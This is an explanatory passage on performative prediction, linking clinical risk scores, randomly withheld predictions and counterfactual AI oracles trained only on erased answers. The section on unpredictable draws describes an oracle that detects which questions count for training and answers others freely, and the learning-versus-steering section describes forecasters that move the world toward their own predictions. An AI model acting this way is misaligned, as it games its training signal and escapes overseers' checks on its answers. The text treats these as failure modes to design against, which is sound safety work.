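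The treatment in this simulation is far more powerful than most real ones. It divides the odds of the event by about 22,000 for a patient with an average response. The figures therefore show how large the error can become when treatment almost always works. The error would be much smaller with a drug that cuts risk by a quarter.

Ansari and colleagues propose correcting the error by adding back the events that the model prevented. In the example with 1,000 patients, the model lowered the event rate by 6 percentage points, from 14% to 8%, and doctors received alerts for 20% of patients. The correction therefore adds 6% / 0.2 = 30 percentage points to the observed positive predictive value of 20%, which gives the true figure of 50%. This evaluates the model against score-withheld risk, as described in the previous section, because it estimates what would have happened without the model.

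But nobody observes the 14% once the model is in use. The method estimates the reduction from the effect of the treatment and the number of extra patients who received it, so it fails if doctors have unrecorded reasons for treating some patients. In the simulations, the correction tracked the true values closely, but the simulated clinicians used no information that the model lacked, so the simulations did not test for this problem. The correction also assumes that the model affects treatment only through its alerts. A doctor who withholds treatment because a patient's score is low would violate that assumption.

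### When a harmful model looks accurate

In the cases so far, doctors gave more treatment to patients with a bad forecast. When a treatment is scarce or has severe side effects, they may instead reserve it for patients with a good forecast. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that in such cases a model can seem to work well because acting on its forecasts harmed patients.

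In one example, a medical centre has been giving radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer, and experts advise it to treat fewer people because of the side effects. The centre decides to keep the therapy for those who are likely to live longest, and researchers build a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows. People with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the centre stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones, so the centre has stopped treating the people who benefited and now treats only people who do not.

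Van Amsterdam and colleagues give no figures for this example, so the ones here are invented. Suppose 100 people have slow-growing tumours and 100 have fast-growing tumours. If everyone receives radiotherapy, 60 people in the slow-growing group and 40 in the fast-growing group survive for six months. If no one receives it, 60 in the slow-growing group still survive, but only 20 in the fast-growing group do.

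The model predicts survival of 60% and 40%, and its AUC on the old records is 0.60. After the centre changes its policy, survival is 60% and 20%, and the AUC is 0.71. The model now seems better at predicting who will survive, although twenty more people have died within six months.

The formal result covers one treatment and one feature with two values, such as slow and fast growth. Before the model was deployed, doctors treated either everyone or no one. Afterwards they treat only patients whose predicted probability of the outcome is above a threshold, so exactly one group's treatment changes. The proportion of patients in each group stays the same. Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model *self-fulfilling* if its AUC stays the same or rises after deployment, and *harmful* if one group's outcomes become worse than before. If doctors reserve the treatment for patients with a good forecast,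 and the treatment harms neither group, the model is always self-fulfilling, whatever its AUC on the old records.

The AUC rises when the gap between the two groups widens. That can happen because the group with the better prognosis did better or because the other group did worse, and the AUC does not distinguish between them. Someone who knows the earlier treatment policy can:

| Whom doctors treat after deployment | Whom they treated before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
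|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good forecast | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with a good forecast | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a bad forecast | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a bad forecast | No one | Harm | Benefit |

The radiotherapy example belongs in the first row. The last row includes cases like those Ansari and colleagues describe, in which a new treatment helps the patients a model flags, so the AUC falls. A hospital that kept models whose AUC rose and withdrew those whose AUC fell would make the wrong decision in both cases.

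A check of *calibration* would have revealed the problem in the radiotherapy example. A model is calibrated if, of the patients it gives a 40% chance of survival, 40% survive. Here only 20% did. But calibration also fails when a model helps patients, since a successful treatment makes the old predictions wrong too. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model which is calibrated on the old records, and is still calibrated after doctors start to use it, cannot have improved treatment decisions, because for each group either the treatment did not change or the change had no effect.

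Retraining would remove even this warning sign. If the researchers fit the radiotherapy model to the new records, it will predict 60% survival for slow-growing tumours and 20% for fast-growing ones. With a threshold of 50%, for instance, the centre will continue to refuse radiotherapy to people with fast-growing tumours, and 20% of them will survive. The model will then be perfectly calibrated, and further retraining will not change it. Naive updating makes the mistake permanent here because a poor prognosis leads doctors to withhold treatment. In the heart attack example, a poor prognosis leads to treatment, so naive updating makes the scores swing back and forth instead.

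Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's 2023 survey, also called *Performative Prediction*, compares stable points to echo chambers, because the data a model generates there give no reason to change it. To discover the harm, the centre would have to look at records from before it used the model or give radiotherapy to some of the people its policy excludes.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues present a hypothetical case, a proof and computer simulations, not evidence that a particular hospital has harmed patients in this way. Their simulations suggest that the problem can arise under ordinary conditions, since some harmful models gained more than 0.1 in AUC with treatments of ordinary strength that help patients on average. Doctors also use real scores as in the example. The Manchester score for small cell lung cancer is meant to spare patients with a poor prognosis from treatment that doctors expect to be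 futile. Whether such a score does harm depends on whether the treatment really is futile for those patients.

The table applies only to a simple setting in which doctors had treated everyone or no one, which is rare. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend it only for looking back at models that hospitals introduced without a proper evaluation. For new models they prefer a trial that randomly gives some caregivers access to the model and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients. They note that American and European regulators' guidance on monitoring medical AI seems to focus on predictive performance.

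### Learning and steering

Developers of an AI forecaster can meet the same problems, as Armstrong and O'Rourke's toy market shows. In this market, a company earns 6 if nobody sees a forecast of its profit, and 4.2 plus 60% of the forecast if the public sees it. Suppose developers train a forecaster on records from before its forecasts were public, then retrain it every year on the latest profit.

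| Year | Published forecast | Profit | Error | Distance of forecast from 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 7.8 | 1.8 | 0 |
| 2 | 7.8 | 8.88 | 1.08 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 8.88 | 9.53 | 0.65 | 2.88 |
| Eventually | 10.5 | 10.5 | 0 | 4.5 |

The forecasts climb steadily instead of oscillating, because a higher forecast raises the profit. The developers see the error shrink every year and may well conclude that the forecaster is learning about the company. But if they wanted to know what the profit would be without the forecast's influence, the first year's forecast was exactly right and the forecasts have become less accurate every year since. Ordinary retraining causes this even if the forecaster has no tendency to seek influence.

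Hardt's calculation would not recover the uninfluenced profit of 6 here. From the first three forecasts, it correctly gives a β of 0.6, but it gives a stable part of 4.2. That is the profit if the public read a forecast of zero, which differs from the profit if the public read no forecast. In the heart attack example, a forecast of zero and no forecast led to the same outcome only because doctors treated nobody in either case.

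Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe two ways for a model to predict well. It can fit the world as it currently is, which they call *learning*, or it can move the world to a state in which its predictions are more accurate, which they call *steering*. They split a model's error after deployment accordingly:

error after deployment = error in the current world + change in error that deployment causes.

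Let the current world be the market without a public forecast, and let error mean squared error. A forecast of 6 has an error of 0 in that world, and publishing it adds 1.8² = 3.24. A forecast of 10.5 has an error of 4.5² = 20.25, and publishing it removes all of that error. Developers who have only the published forecasts and the profits that followed can calculate the total error after publication, but not how much of it comes from the error in the current world and how much from the change that publication caused.

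Forecasts that steer outcomes in opposite directions can also earn the same score. In Heitzig's startup example, announced chances of 10% and 90% both come true, and each has an average squared error of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. A forecaster would also average 0.09 by correctly giving 10% to startups whose chance was 10% whatever anyone announced. The score is therefore the same whether the forecaster recognised weak companies, ruined promising ones or made them succeed. Suppose that half of the startups would have succeeded without any forecast. An unread forecast of 50% would then be correct, but its average squared error would be 0.25, so it would rank below a forecast that moved their chance of success to 10% or 90%.

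Testing the forecaster on more of its existing users may not reveal whether its accuracy comes from learning or from steering people towards its forecasts. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) examines what developers can infer about a whole population, such as all potential users of an app, from a sample of existing users when both groups react to its predictions. In the worst case, the sample's reactions make the predictions true while the wider population's reactions make them false, so the forecaster looks accurate on the people its developers can observe but is wrong about everyone else. To tell learning from steering, developers need some outcomes that the forecast did not influence, and the most direct way to get them is to withhold some forecasts at random.

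## Why does withholding predictions at random recover the uninfluenced forecast?

Suppose a hospital's computer calculates a risk score for every patient and hides one score in ten at random. Doctors treat the patients with hidden scores as they would if the scores did not exist, so these patients' outcomes are examples of Y(0), the outcome with the prediction withheld. Because the selection was random, their outcomes are also a fair guide to what would have happened to similar patients if their scores had been hidden too. The same reasoning applies to an AI oracle's erasure events.

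### From withheld cases to everyone

In the notation used so far, where D = 0 means that nobody sees the prediction,

E[Y | D = 0, X = x] = E[Y(0) | D = 0, X = x] = E[Y(0) | X = x].

The first equality holds because the recorded outcome is Y(0) whenever D = 0. The second holds because the random draw is independent of what would happen to the patient without a score. The right-hand side is the uninfluenced forecast, and the hospital can calculate the left-hand side from its records as long as they include some withheld cases with features x to average.

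To find this average, developers can choose the predictions m(x) that minimise the total

Σ (1 − D)(Y − m(X))².

The factor 1 − D is 1 for a withheld case and 0 otherwise, so patients whose doctors saw the score add nothing to the total. Among patients with features x, the total is smallest when m(x) equals the average outcome of the withheld cases.

The second equality fails if scores are not withheld at random. The two equal hidden groups from the earlier example have untreated risks of 60% and 20%, so if nobody takes the drug without a score, the score-withheld risk is 40%. Now suppose the hospital counts a score as withheld whenever the doctor did not open it. Doctors can partly tell the groups apart, and they open 80% of the scores in the high-risk group but only 20% in the other. The event rate among patients with unopened scores is then 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 20% = 28%. This is confounding,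 because the patient's condition affects both whether the doctor opens the score and the chance of a heart attack.

The chance of withholding can differ between patients. A hospital could withhold 20% of younger patients' scores and 2% of older patients' scores, as long as the draw is random within each age group and the model includes age. Suppose each group has 1,000 patients, and their risks when scores are withheld are 10% for the younger group and 30% for the older. The hospital withholds 200 and 20 scores, and sees about 20 and 6 events. The rate within each age group is correct, but the rate across the whole holdout set is 12% (26 of 220), compared with 20% for all the patients.

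### The oracle's reward

Suppose people ask a counterfactual oracle about a measurable quantity F, such as a share price in three months' time. Let o be the oracle's answer and E the event that the answer is erased before anyone reads it. If E occurs, the oracle's reward is S(F, o), where S is a proper scoring rule. If E does not occur, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and people read the answer only after the shutdown.

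Armstrong and O'Rourke write the reward as

R = I_E · S(F, o),

where I_E is 1 if the erasure event occurs and 0 otherwise. The expected reward for an answer o is therefore P(E) · E[S(F, o) | E]. The oracle's answer cannot change P(E), because the draw is random. It cannot change F in an erasure event either, because nobody reads it. The best answer is then the one that maximises the expected score given erasure, and for a proper scoring rule that is E[F | E].

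They give a general recipe for such rules, which sets S(F, o) = g(o) + (F − o)g′(o) for any strictly convex function g (one whose graph curves upwards). If the average of F given erasure is m, the expected score is g(o) + (m − o)g′(o). Its slope in o is (m − o)g″(o), which is positive below m and negative above it, so the expected score is highest at o = m. Choosing g(o) = o² gives −(F − o)² + F², which is the squared-error penalty plus a term that an unread answer cannot affect.

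A holdout set and an erasure event therefore lead to the same calculation.

| | Clinical holdout set | Counterfactual oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Case | A patient with features X | A question |
| Outcome | Y | F |
| Nobody sees the prediction | D = 0 | E occurs |
| Weight on the prediction's error | 1 − D | I_E |
| Best prediction | E[Y given D = 0 and X] | E[F given E] |

Recovering the uninfluenced forecast requires giving zero reward to answers that people read. In the toy market, consider the company with a baseline profit of 6, with erasure events occurring 1% of the time and a squared-error penalty as the score. If only erased answers count, the best forecast is 6. If the designers scored every answer, the 99% of cases in which people read the forecast would dominate, and the best forecast would be about 10.2, close to the fixed point of 10.5.

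The scoring rule only gets the oracle to report E[F | E], which is the first half of the clinical argument. A random draw supplies the second half. Suppose that health officials leave the oracle's forecast of winter infections unread only when their own doctors expect a mild season. An oracle without access to the doctors' opinions would correctly learn how many infections occur in winters that look mild, so its forecasts would be too low for winters in general, just as the 28% was too low for patients in general.

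The automatic system must also be able to find out what happened. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's example, an oracle is asked whether a medical treatment will work, and its answer is useful only if somebody tests the treatment when an erasure event occurs. They warn against putting the same question to a second oracle after an erasure. Several different questions can share one erasure event, though, and the reward is then I_E times the sum of the scores. This resembles withholding predictions for a whole hospital instead of for individual patients.

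### The experiment with 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design in the toy market, which contains 26 fictional companies with whole-number baseline profits from 0 to 25. A company with a baseline of b earns 0.7b + 0.6o after the public reads a forecast of o. The oracle was a neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units. Its only input was the company's identity, and its output was a profit forecast. It learned only from episodes with an erasure event.

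During training, the network's mean squared error fell to zero in episodes where its forecast was erased before anyone read it. The error did not fall to zero in episodes where the public read the forecast, because the network was predicting what profits would be if nobody read it.

The size of the second error follows from the profit rule. A correct uninfluenced forecast is b, but after the public reads it the profit is 0.7b + 0.6b = 1.3b, so the forecast is too low by 0.3b. The average of b² over the 26 companies is 212.5, so the mean squared error is 0.09 × 212.5, or about 19. The typical error is therefore more than 4, even though the forecasts would be exactly right if the public did not read them.

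A forecaster retrained on published outcomes instead overestimates the baseline. As shown earlier, its forecasts climb to the fixed point, which is 1.75b for a company with a baseline of b.

| What the forecaster learns from | Final forecast | Mean squared error if nobody reads it | Mean squared error if the public reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erased episodes only | b | 0 | 19.1 |
| Published forecasts only | 1.75b | 119.5 | 0 |

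Anyone who checked only the forecasts that people read would choose the second forecaster, even if they wanted to know b.

The experiment confirms that the reward rule works as the algebra predicts, but it is an easy test. The profits contain no random noise, each company comes up repeatedly, and the network has to learn only 26 numbers. A real oracle would have to learn from erased answers to some questions how to answer different ones. If 1% of answers are erased, its operators would also need to ask about 100,000 questions to get 1,000 erased episodes.

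### Why the draw must be unpredictable

Wei Dai's *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (2019) restates the proposal in the ordinary terms of machine learning. In supervised learning, a system produces an output for each example, and a training procedure adjusts the system to bring its outputs closer to the correct answers, or "labels". An erasure event simply means that the current question has become a training example. The design then needs four things:

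- The only thing that responds to the oracle's answer during a training episode is a simple automatic calculation of how far it is from the label.
- The oracle's answer has no influence on the label. The people or systems that produce the label may see the question, but not the answer.
- Training continues while people use the oracle, so that it can adapt as the world changes.
- Chance decides which questions become training examples.

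Each of these has a clinical counterpart. A panel that decides whether a patient in the holdout set had a heart attack may read the patient's notes but should not see the hidden score. Developers collect a new holdout set for each update because patients and treatments change. Dai warns that an oracle might still perform very badly during a change, until continued training has adapted it.

On the fourth point, Dai quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who wants the draw to take place after the system has produced its answer. If the system cannot predict the draw, it cannot distinguish the questions that count for training from the rest, so good behaviour on the training questions is evidence of good behaviour on the others.

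This method can fail if the oracle receives a clue about the draw, such as a different question format on days when erasure is possible. The oracle can then give one answer, o₁, when the clue indicates erasure and another, o₀, when it does not. If the clue is perfect, the expected reward is P(E) · E[S(F, o₁) | E], which does not depend on o₀, so training does not constrain the answers people actually use. For example, an oracle that forecasts 6 when nobody will read the answer gets the same expected reward whether its published answer is 6, 10.5 or 1,000.

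Clinical trials have a similar safeguard, *concealed allocation*, which means that the people who enrol patients cannot know which group the next patient will join. A doctor who can see that the next patient's score will stay hidden, and who believes that the score helps, may hold back a very sick patient and enrol somebody healthier first. The patients with hidden scores would then be healthier than the others, and the second equality in the clinical argument would fail. Even a random list can be predictable. If it assigns patients in blocks of four, with two hidden scores in each, anyone who knows this and has seen the first three assignments in a block can work out the fourth.

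Concealed allocation stops people from sorting cases between the two groups. An unpredictable draw also stops the predictor from giving different answers in the two groups. Developers of an ordinary risk score can usually ignore this second danger, because they train the score on finished records and then apply one fixed formula to everyone. A mild version would arise if the formula included something closely tied to the draw, such as the patient's hospital when the draw decides which whole hospitals go without the score.

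Hospitals can already automate much of this procedure. *Generating evidence using electronic alerts during routine care* describes a trial at University College Hospital, London, of an alert that suggested restricting fluids for patients with acute heart failure. The paper reports that screening, consent, the random draw and the recording of outcomes all took place through the electronic health record and routine care, without a dedicated research team. This was a small feasibility test at one hospital, but its computerised draw and automatic records are close to what an oracle's operators would need.

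### How many predictions to withhold

Armstrong and O'Rourke ask only that the probability of erasure be small. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues work out how large a holdout set should be. A large one leaves many patients without a useful score, while a small one produces an inaccurate score for everyone else. They write the total cost as

ℓ(n) = k₁n + k₂(n)(N − n).

Here N is the number of patients in one period, n is the number in the holdout set, k₁ is the average cost for a patient without a score, and k₂(n) is the average cost for a patient whose score comes from a model trained on n people. "Cost" can mean the number of adverse events or include the expense of treatment.

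The holdout set has a best size, n, under four conditions. The care of patients without a score must not depend on how many of them there are. More training data must make the score more useful, and each additional patient must help less than the one before. A poor score must do worse than usual care and a good one better. The best holdout set is always larger than the smallest one that would produce a score as good as usual care.

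A simple case shows how the best size depends on N. Measure costs relative to those under a perfect score, and suppose that k₂(n) = c/n for some constant c. Then

ℓ(n) = k₁n + cN/n − c,

which is smallest when n = √(cN/k₁). If the population is 100 times as large, the holdout set should be only 10 times as large, so the share of people who go without a score falls by a factor of 10.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues also compare how the total cost of each strategy, relative to perfect knowledge, grows with the population size N. It grows in proportion to N^(2/3) if developers use holdout sets and update more often in larger populations, and at least in proportion to N if they never update the score or update it naively. In a population 1,000 times as large, the cost would be roughly 100 times as high with holdout sets and at least 1,000 times as high without them.

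This result requires frequent updates. If the time between updates is fixed, total harm grows in proportion to N even with a holdout set, because the score goes out of date before each update. Total harm still approaches that of an ideal strategy in which developers receive the uninfluenced data without withholding anyone's score. The proofs assume that risks change gradually, that the harm from a bad score is proportional to its squared error, and that this error shrinks in proportion to 1/n. If risks do not change at all, the best strategy is to keep the original score and withhold nothing.

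Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues apply the method to ASPRE, the score for pre-eclampsia. They imagine a population of 5 million with 80,000 pregnancies a year and a score that is updated every five years, so N is 400,000. Doctors give aspirin to the 10% of women who seem at highest risk. Under existing guidelines, without the score, 2.35% of women would develop pre-eclampsia.

The paper's abstract recommends a holdout set of around 10,000 women. In the detailed analysis, one method gives 12,684 (90% confidence interval 10,811 to 14,556) and a more flexible method gives 13,313. With a holdout set of 12,684, the risk for women who receive the updated score is 2.03%, and 8,177 cases are expected over five years, compared with about 9,400 if nobody had a score.

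The holdout set contains about 3% of the women. On these figures, about 299 of them would develop pre-eclampsia, about 41 more than if they had received the updated score. The exact size of the holdout set matters little, since the sizes recommended by the two methods lead to expected totals only 13 cases apart. These numbers are uncertain because Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues did not have the original ASPRE data and used synthetic data to estimate how accuracy improves with sample size.

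An oracle's operators face the same trade-off between losing answers now and getting better ones later. The square-root rule suggests that a heavily used oracle could withhold a smaller share of its answers. But the rule assumes that the outcome of one case improves predictions for the others, which is reasonable for thousands of pregnancies with the same few measurements and less clearly so for an oracle asked about rainfall, then an election, then a company.

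### What withholding costs in practice

The cost of withholding a prediction depends on how much difference it makes, and completed trials have given very different answers.

The MARS-ED trial tested RISKINDEX, a machine-learning score, in the emergency department of a Dutch hospital, Maastricht University Medical Center+. RISKINDEX uses a patient's age, sex and routine laboratory results to estimate the chance of death within 31 days. According to its protocol, *Machine learning for risk stratification in the emergency department (MARS-ED)*, the trial aimed to test the score's accuracy and to count how often doctors changed a treatment plan after seeing it.

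According to ReachMD's *MARS-ED Trial* (2026), a computer randomly assigned 1,303 adults to two groups. Doctors saw the score for 644 patients but not for the other 659. In the first group, they examined each patient and made a preliminary plan before looking at the score. They changed the plan for one patient. In each group, 45 patients died within 31 days (7.0% with the score and 6.8% without it). Hospital admissions, lengths of stay and use of intensive care were also similar.

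The score predicted better than the doctors' own intuition, with an AUC of 0.84 compared with 0.73 to 0.76 for three questions about that intuition. But doctors rarely acted on the score, so Y(0) and Y(1) were nearly the same for almost everyone. Withholding it therefore did patients little or no harm, and retraining it on patients whose doctors had seen it would have introduced little bias. The death rates alone could not establish this, because a trial of this size could easily miss a difference of two percentage points, but the fact that only one plan changed is stronger evidence. Doctors might respond more if they saw the score before making a plan.

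A trial of an AI system that reads electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity, had a very different result. When the system found a high risk, it alerted the doctors of some patients but not others. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* reports that among high-risk patients, 0.2% died of cardiac causes with alerts and 2.4% without them. Topol's *When medical AI is lifesaving* gives the main result as a 17% reduction in deaths from any cause within 90 days, with a 31% reduction in the high-risk group.

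If the point estimate is correct, withholding these alerts from 1,000 high-risk patients would lead to about 22 additional cardiac deaths, but the confidence interval is wide and the alerts could prevent far fewer. By the same estimate, a developer who retrained the system only on patients with alerts would see a cardiac death rate one-twelfth as high as the uninfluenced rate. When a prediction helps patients more, its developers have a greater need for withheld cases, but withholding also does more harm.

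Most holdout designs do not calculate scores for patients in the holdout set. A trial at Vanderbilt's children's hospital came closer to an erasure event. VUMC News' *AI predicts blood clot risk in hospitalized children* (2023) describes a model that used 11 factors to calculate every child's risk of a blood clot each day. Over 15 months and 17,000 hospital stays, researchers shared the scores with treatment teams for one randomly chosen group and hid them for the other. Researchers can compare the hidden scores with outcomes the scores did not influence, to test the current model as well as train the next one.

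### Who may go without a score?

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues allow for cases in which it would be unacceptable for even one patient to go without a score. In their formula k₁ is then infinite, so no holdout set is worth using. Chislett and colleagues examine when withholding scores is acceptable, mainly in the UK's National Health Service.

The central argument for holdout sets is that every alternative also harms some patients. A doctor who has an accurate score should use it for their current patient. But if every doctor does so, developers have no data unaffected by the score, the next version is worse, and all later patients suffer. A health service that considers its patients as a group therefore has a reason to withhold some scores, even though each patient would be better off with one. Patients without a score still have access to every treatment.

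The arguments against a holdout set are that the health service withholds something useful from some people to benefit others, usually without asking them, and that a patient who does not know about the holdout set would reasonably expect a doctor to use an available score. The standard defence of randomised trials, *clinical equipoise*, does not help much. It means that the medical community does not know which option is better, which may be true when a score is new. Once there is evidence that the score helps, doctors know that the holdout group has the worse option, and if the evidence shows that it does not help, there is no reason to keep using it. The electrocardiogram trial was therefore easier to justify before anyone knew its result than a permanent holdout set would be afterwards.

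Asking for consent would meet some of these objections but would weaken the statistical argument. Chislett and colleagues compare three ways to choose the patients:

| Method | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Choose individual patients at random | The holdout set represents the population | Patients do not consent, and a doctor treats neighbouring patients differently |
| Choose whole hospitals or areas at random | Everyone in one place receives the same care | Care depends on where people live, and the chosen places may be unusual |
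| Ask for volunteers | Patients agree and can withdraw | Volunteers differ from other patients |

Relying on volunteers creates a similar problem to letting doctors choose which scores to open. If health-conscious people volunteer more often, and the model has no measure of that trait, the average outcome among volunteers is not E[Y(0) | X]. Balancing the volunteers by age or sex does not correct for unrecorded differences. Consent also does not make it acceptable to expose volunteers to serious harm.

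Chislett and colleagues illustrate their view with two models. SPARRA estimates the risk of an emergency hospital admission within a year for people in Scotland, and family doctors can see new scores each month. The danger is rarely immediate and the score is only one of many things that affect a doctor's decision, so withholding it is likely to do little harm. The Epic Sepsis Model checks hospital patients every 15 minutes for signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An alert may lead to treatment within minutes, and the patients are too ill to be fairly asked for consent. Chislett and colleagues conclude that a holdout set for this model would be a gross violation of research ethics, with or without consent.

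They do not recommend holdout sets for every model. There can be a case for a random holdout set without consent if the predicted event does not threaten immediate serious harm and the patients are not especially vulnerable. Holding out whole hospitals or areas may add some protection if they represent the population well. They also want health services to consult patients and clinicians first, because secretly withholding predictions could damage public trust.

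Under these criteria, withholding is easiest to justify for the predictions that matter least, and a life-saving model may have no acceptable source of uninfluenced data. An oracle's operators would have the same difficulty with a question about an approaching hurricane. They might also have a harder problem with consent, since withholding a warning can harm people who never asked the oracle anything.

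### Learning from the other patients

Developers can reduce the harm by withholding fewer predictions and making better use of the remaining data. In the methods described so far, they discard the outcomes of everyone whose predictions were not withheld. *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (Chen, Sjoding and Wiens, 2025) shows how to use those outcomes when testing a model.

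One example is a trial that randomly assigns a treatment, such as a telephone call after a patient leaves hospital. The aim is to measure a model's AUC for predicting what happens without the treatment. The standard method uses only the control group. Averaging the AUCs of the two groups uses every patient's data but gives a biased estimate, because the treatment changes which patients have the event being predicted.

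Their method, *nuisance parameter weighting*, combines the control group's uncorrected AUC with a corrected AUC from the treated group. Nuisance parameters are quantities that statisticians estimate only as a step towards the one they want. Here they are ω(x), the risk without treatment, and τ(x), the change in risk that treatment causes. The method makes the correction in two ways and averages the results.

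- The first ignores what happened to the treated patients. If ω(x) is 40% for a certain patient, the patient counts as 0.4 of a person with the event and 0.6 of a person without it.
- The second starts from what happened and removes the effect of treatment. Suppose that 20 of 100 similar treated patients had the event and that treatment lowers the risk by 20 percentage points. The correction adds 20 events, for a total of 40.

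Random assignment makes this possible because the treated patients are a fair sample of the same population.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on a trial of 1,518 patients at Michigan Medicine, 58% of whom were due to receive telephone calls. The hospital wanted to know whether a newer model predicted unplanned readmissions better than the index it already used. The researchers drew samples of different sizes from the trial and checked how often each method detected the newer model's modest advantage. To detect it 80% of the time, the standard method needed more than 1,000 patients, including 423 in the control group, while the new method needed 200.

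Another test used 15,806 records of urinary infections for which laboratory results showed whether each of two antibiotics would work, so both potential outcomes were known. The new method ranked 31 prediction models more accurately than the standard method in samples of up to 1,000, while simple averaging was less accurate than the standard method. The new method's advantage shrinks as samples grow, and it depends on good estimates of ω(x) and τ(x).

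The same algebra applies if a score is randomly shown or withheld, instead of a telephone call being randomly assigned. The "treatment" is then showing the score, and ω(x) is the risk when the score is withheld. Developers would still need a holdout set to estimate ω(x), but perhaps a smaller one. The published method is for testing models, not training them, though correcting outcomes for the effect of a prediction could be useful for both.

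This method would be harder to apply to an oracle. A fixed score gives the same number to all patients with the same features, so showing that number has one average effect for each kind of patient. An oracle that keeps learning gives different answers over time, and the effect depends on the answer. In the toy market, a higher published forecast raises the profit by more. Operators would have to estimate the effect again after the oracle changed its answer.

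## What if the uninfluenced outcome never occurs?

Developers can get examples of Y(0) by randomly withholding predictions, but only for the kinds of case where somebody is willing to withhold them. If a hospital always shows doctors the scores of patients with suspected sepsis, its records will never include such a patient whose score was hidden, even after decades.

The argument for random withholding used the average outcome of withheld cases with features x, which is

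E[Y | D = 0, X = x] = E[Y · (1 − D) | X = x] / P(D = 0 | X = x).

If nobody ever withholds the prediction in such cases, this is 0/0, which has no value. The positivity condition excludes that possibility. Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, give a slightly stricter form of it for treatments. For withheld predictions it is

P(D = 0 | X = x) ≥ ε > 0 for every x that occurs in the population.

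The small number ε keeps the chance of withholding from coming arbitrarily close to zero. The condition for untreated risk is the same, with A = 0 (no treatment) in place of D = 0.

Without positivity, we can't determine the score-withheld risk from the records. Suppose doctors see every score in some group of patients, and 22% of the group have a heart attack. The score-withheld risk could be 22%, 30% or 60%, and the records would be identical. *A Formal Treatment of Sequential Ignorability* gives an example in which a first measurement is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and treatment adds 1 to the second measurement. In the data nobody receives treatment, so the two measurements are always equal. A rule that predicts no change for untreated people and a second measurement of 0 for treated people would fit every record. But if everybody received treatment, the second measurement would be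 1 or 2, and the rule would always be wrong.

### Could not occur, or did not occur

A category in the data can be empty for two reasons. In a *deterministic* violation of positivity, people of a certain kind could not have been in the missing situation. In a *stochastic* violation, such people could have been in that situation, but none in the sample were. Zivich and colleagues call the first a problem of identifiability, because even unlimited data would not provide the answer, and the second a problem of estimability, because a larger sample might.

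Medical guidelines often create deterministic violations. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data*, a guide for stroke researchers, gives the example of patients who arrive more than 24 hours after a stroke. Under current guidelines these patients do not receive clot-dissolving drugs, so records cannot show how the drugs would affect them. If doctors always treat a group, records cannot show how its members would do without treatment. Ethical rules can also create violations. If a health service accepts Chislett and colleagues' conclusion that nobody should withhold sepsis alerts, its decision makes P(D = 0) zero for those patients.

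When everyone in a category takes the same action, the data alone don't show whether anyone might have done otherwise. In an example from Zivich and colleagues, all 15 people in one category took a certain action. If each had a 1% chance of not taking it, the probability that all 15 would take it is 0.99¹⁵, or 86%. Researchers therefore need to know how people make the decision to tell whether the chance is 1% or zero.

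Collecting more data helps with stochastic violations when patients fall into a few categories. It helps much less when the features include exact age or blood pressure, because almost every patient is then unique. Developers then have to assume some relationship between patients with similar values, so that they can use data from 54-year-olds to estimate risk for a 55-year-old.

When the missing situation could not occur, developers can narrow the question. They might predict score-withheld risk only for patients whose scores the hospital is willing to hide, or predict what would happen if it hid every score except those for sepsis. They can also report a range for the overall risk. If the score-withheld risk is 20% for nine-tenths of patients and unknown for the rest, the overall risk is between 18% and 28%. This range is valid for the whole group, but the risk for patients in the remaining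 tenth could still be anything from 0% to 100%.

### Small chances and large weights

*Inverse probability weighting* corrects for unequal chances of withholding. Each withheld case counts in inverse proportion to its chance of being withheld, so the estimate for a population of n people is

(1/n) Σ (1 − D) Y / P(D = 0 | X).

In an earlier example, a hospital withheld the scores of 200 out of 1,000 younger patients and 20 out of 1,000 older ones, and saw 20 events among the younger patients and 6 among the older ones. The raw rate was 12%, but the true rate for all the patients was 20%. Weighting corrects this by counting each younger patient in the holdout set as 5 people and each older one as 50, which gives 20 × 5 + 6 × 50 = 400 events among 2,000 people, or 20%.

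A single extra event among the older patients would raise this estimate by 2.5 percentage points. If the hospital instead withheld the score of only one older patient in 1,000, that patient would count as 1,000 people. The estimate would be 55% if the patient had the event and 5% if not. Since the event has a probability of 30%, these estimates average out to the correct 20%, but a hospital that runs the study once can't get an answer near 20%. If the hospital withheld no older patient's score, the weight would be 1/0, which is undefined, and the method would fail.

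The people whose untreated risk matters most tend to have a very small chance of going untreated. *Impact of Near‐Positivity Violations on IPTW‐Estimated Marginal Structural Survival Models* simulates the typical case, in which patients in poor health almost always receive treatment. The few who don't receive it get the largest weights, so an estimate of untreated risk may depend on a handful of very sick people who went untreated for some unusual reason.

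Economists have found the same difficulty in *decision markets*, which pay people to forecast the results of each option before somebody chooses between them. Suppose a company asks experts how well two products would sell, then launches one. It never learns how the other would have sold. Wang and Pfeiffer (2023) explain in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* that to reward honest forecasts, the company must choose partly at random, giving each product some chance of launch, so it will sometimes launch the one the experts think is worse. It can make the chance of this as small as it likes, but the smaller the chance, the more the experts' rewards vary and the larger the company's worst possible loss. If the company divides each reward by the product's chance of launch, a forecast about a product with a 1% chance earns 100 times the unscaled reward if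 that product is launched.

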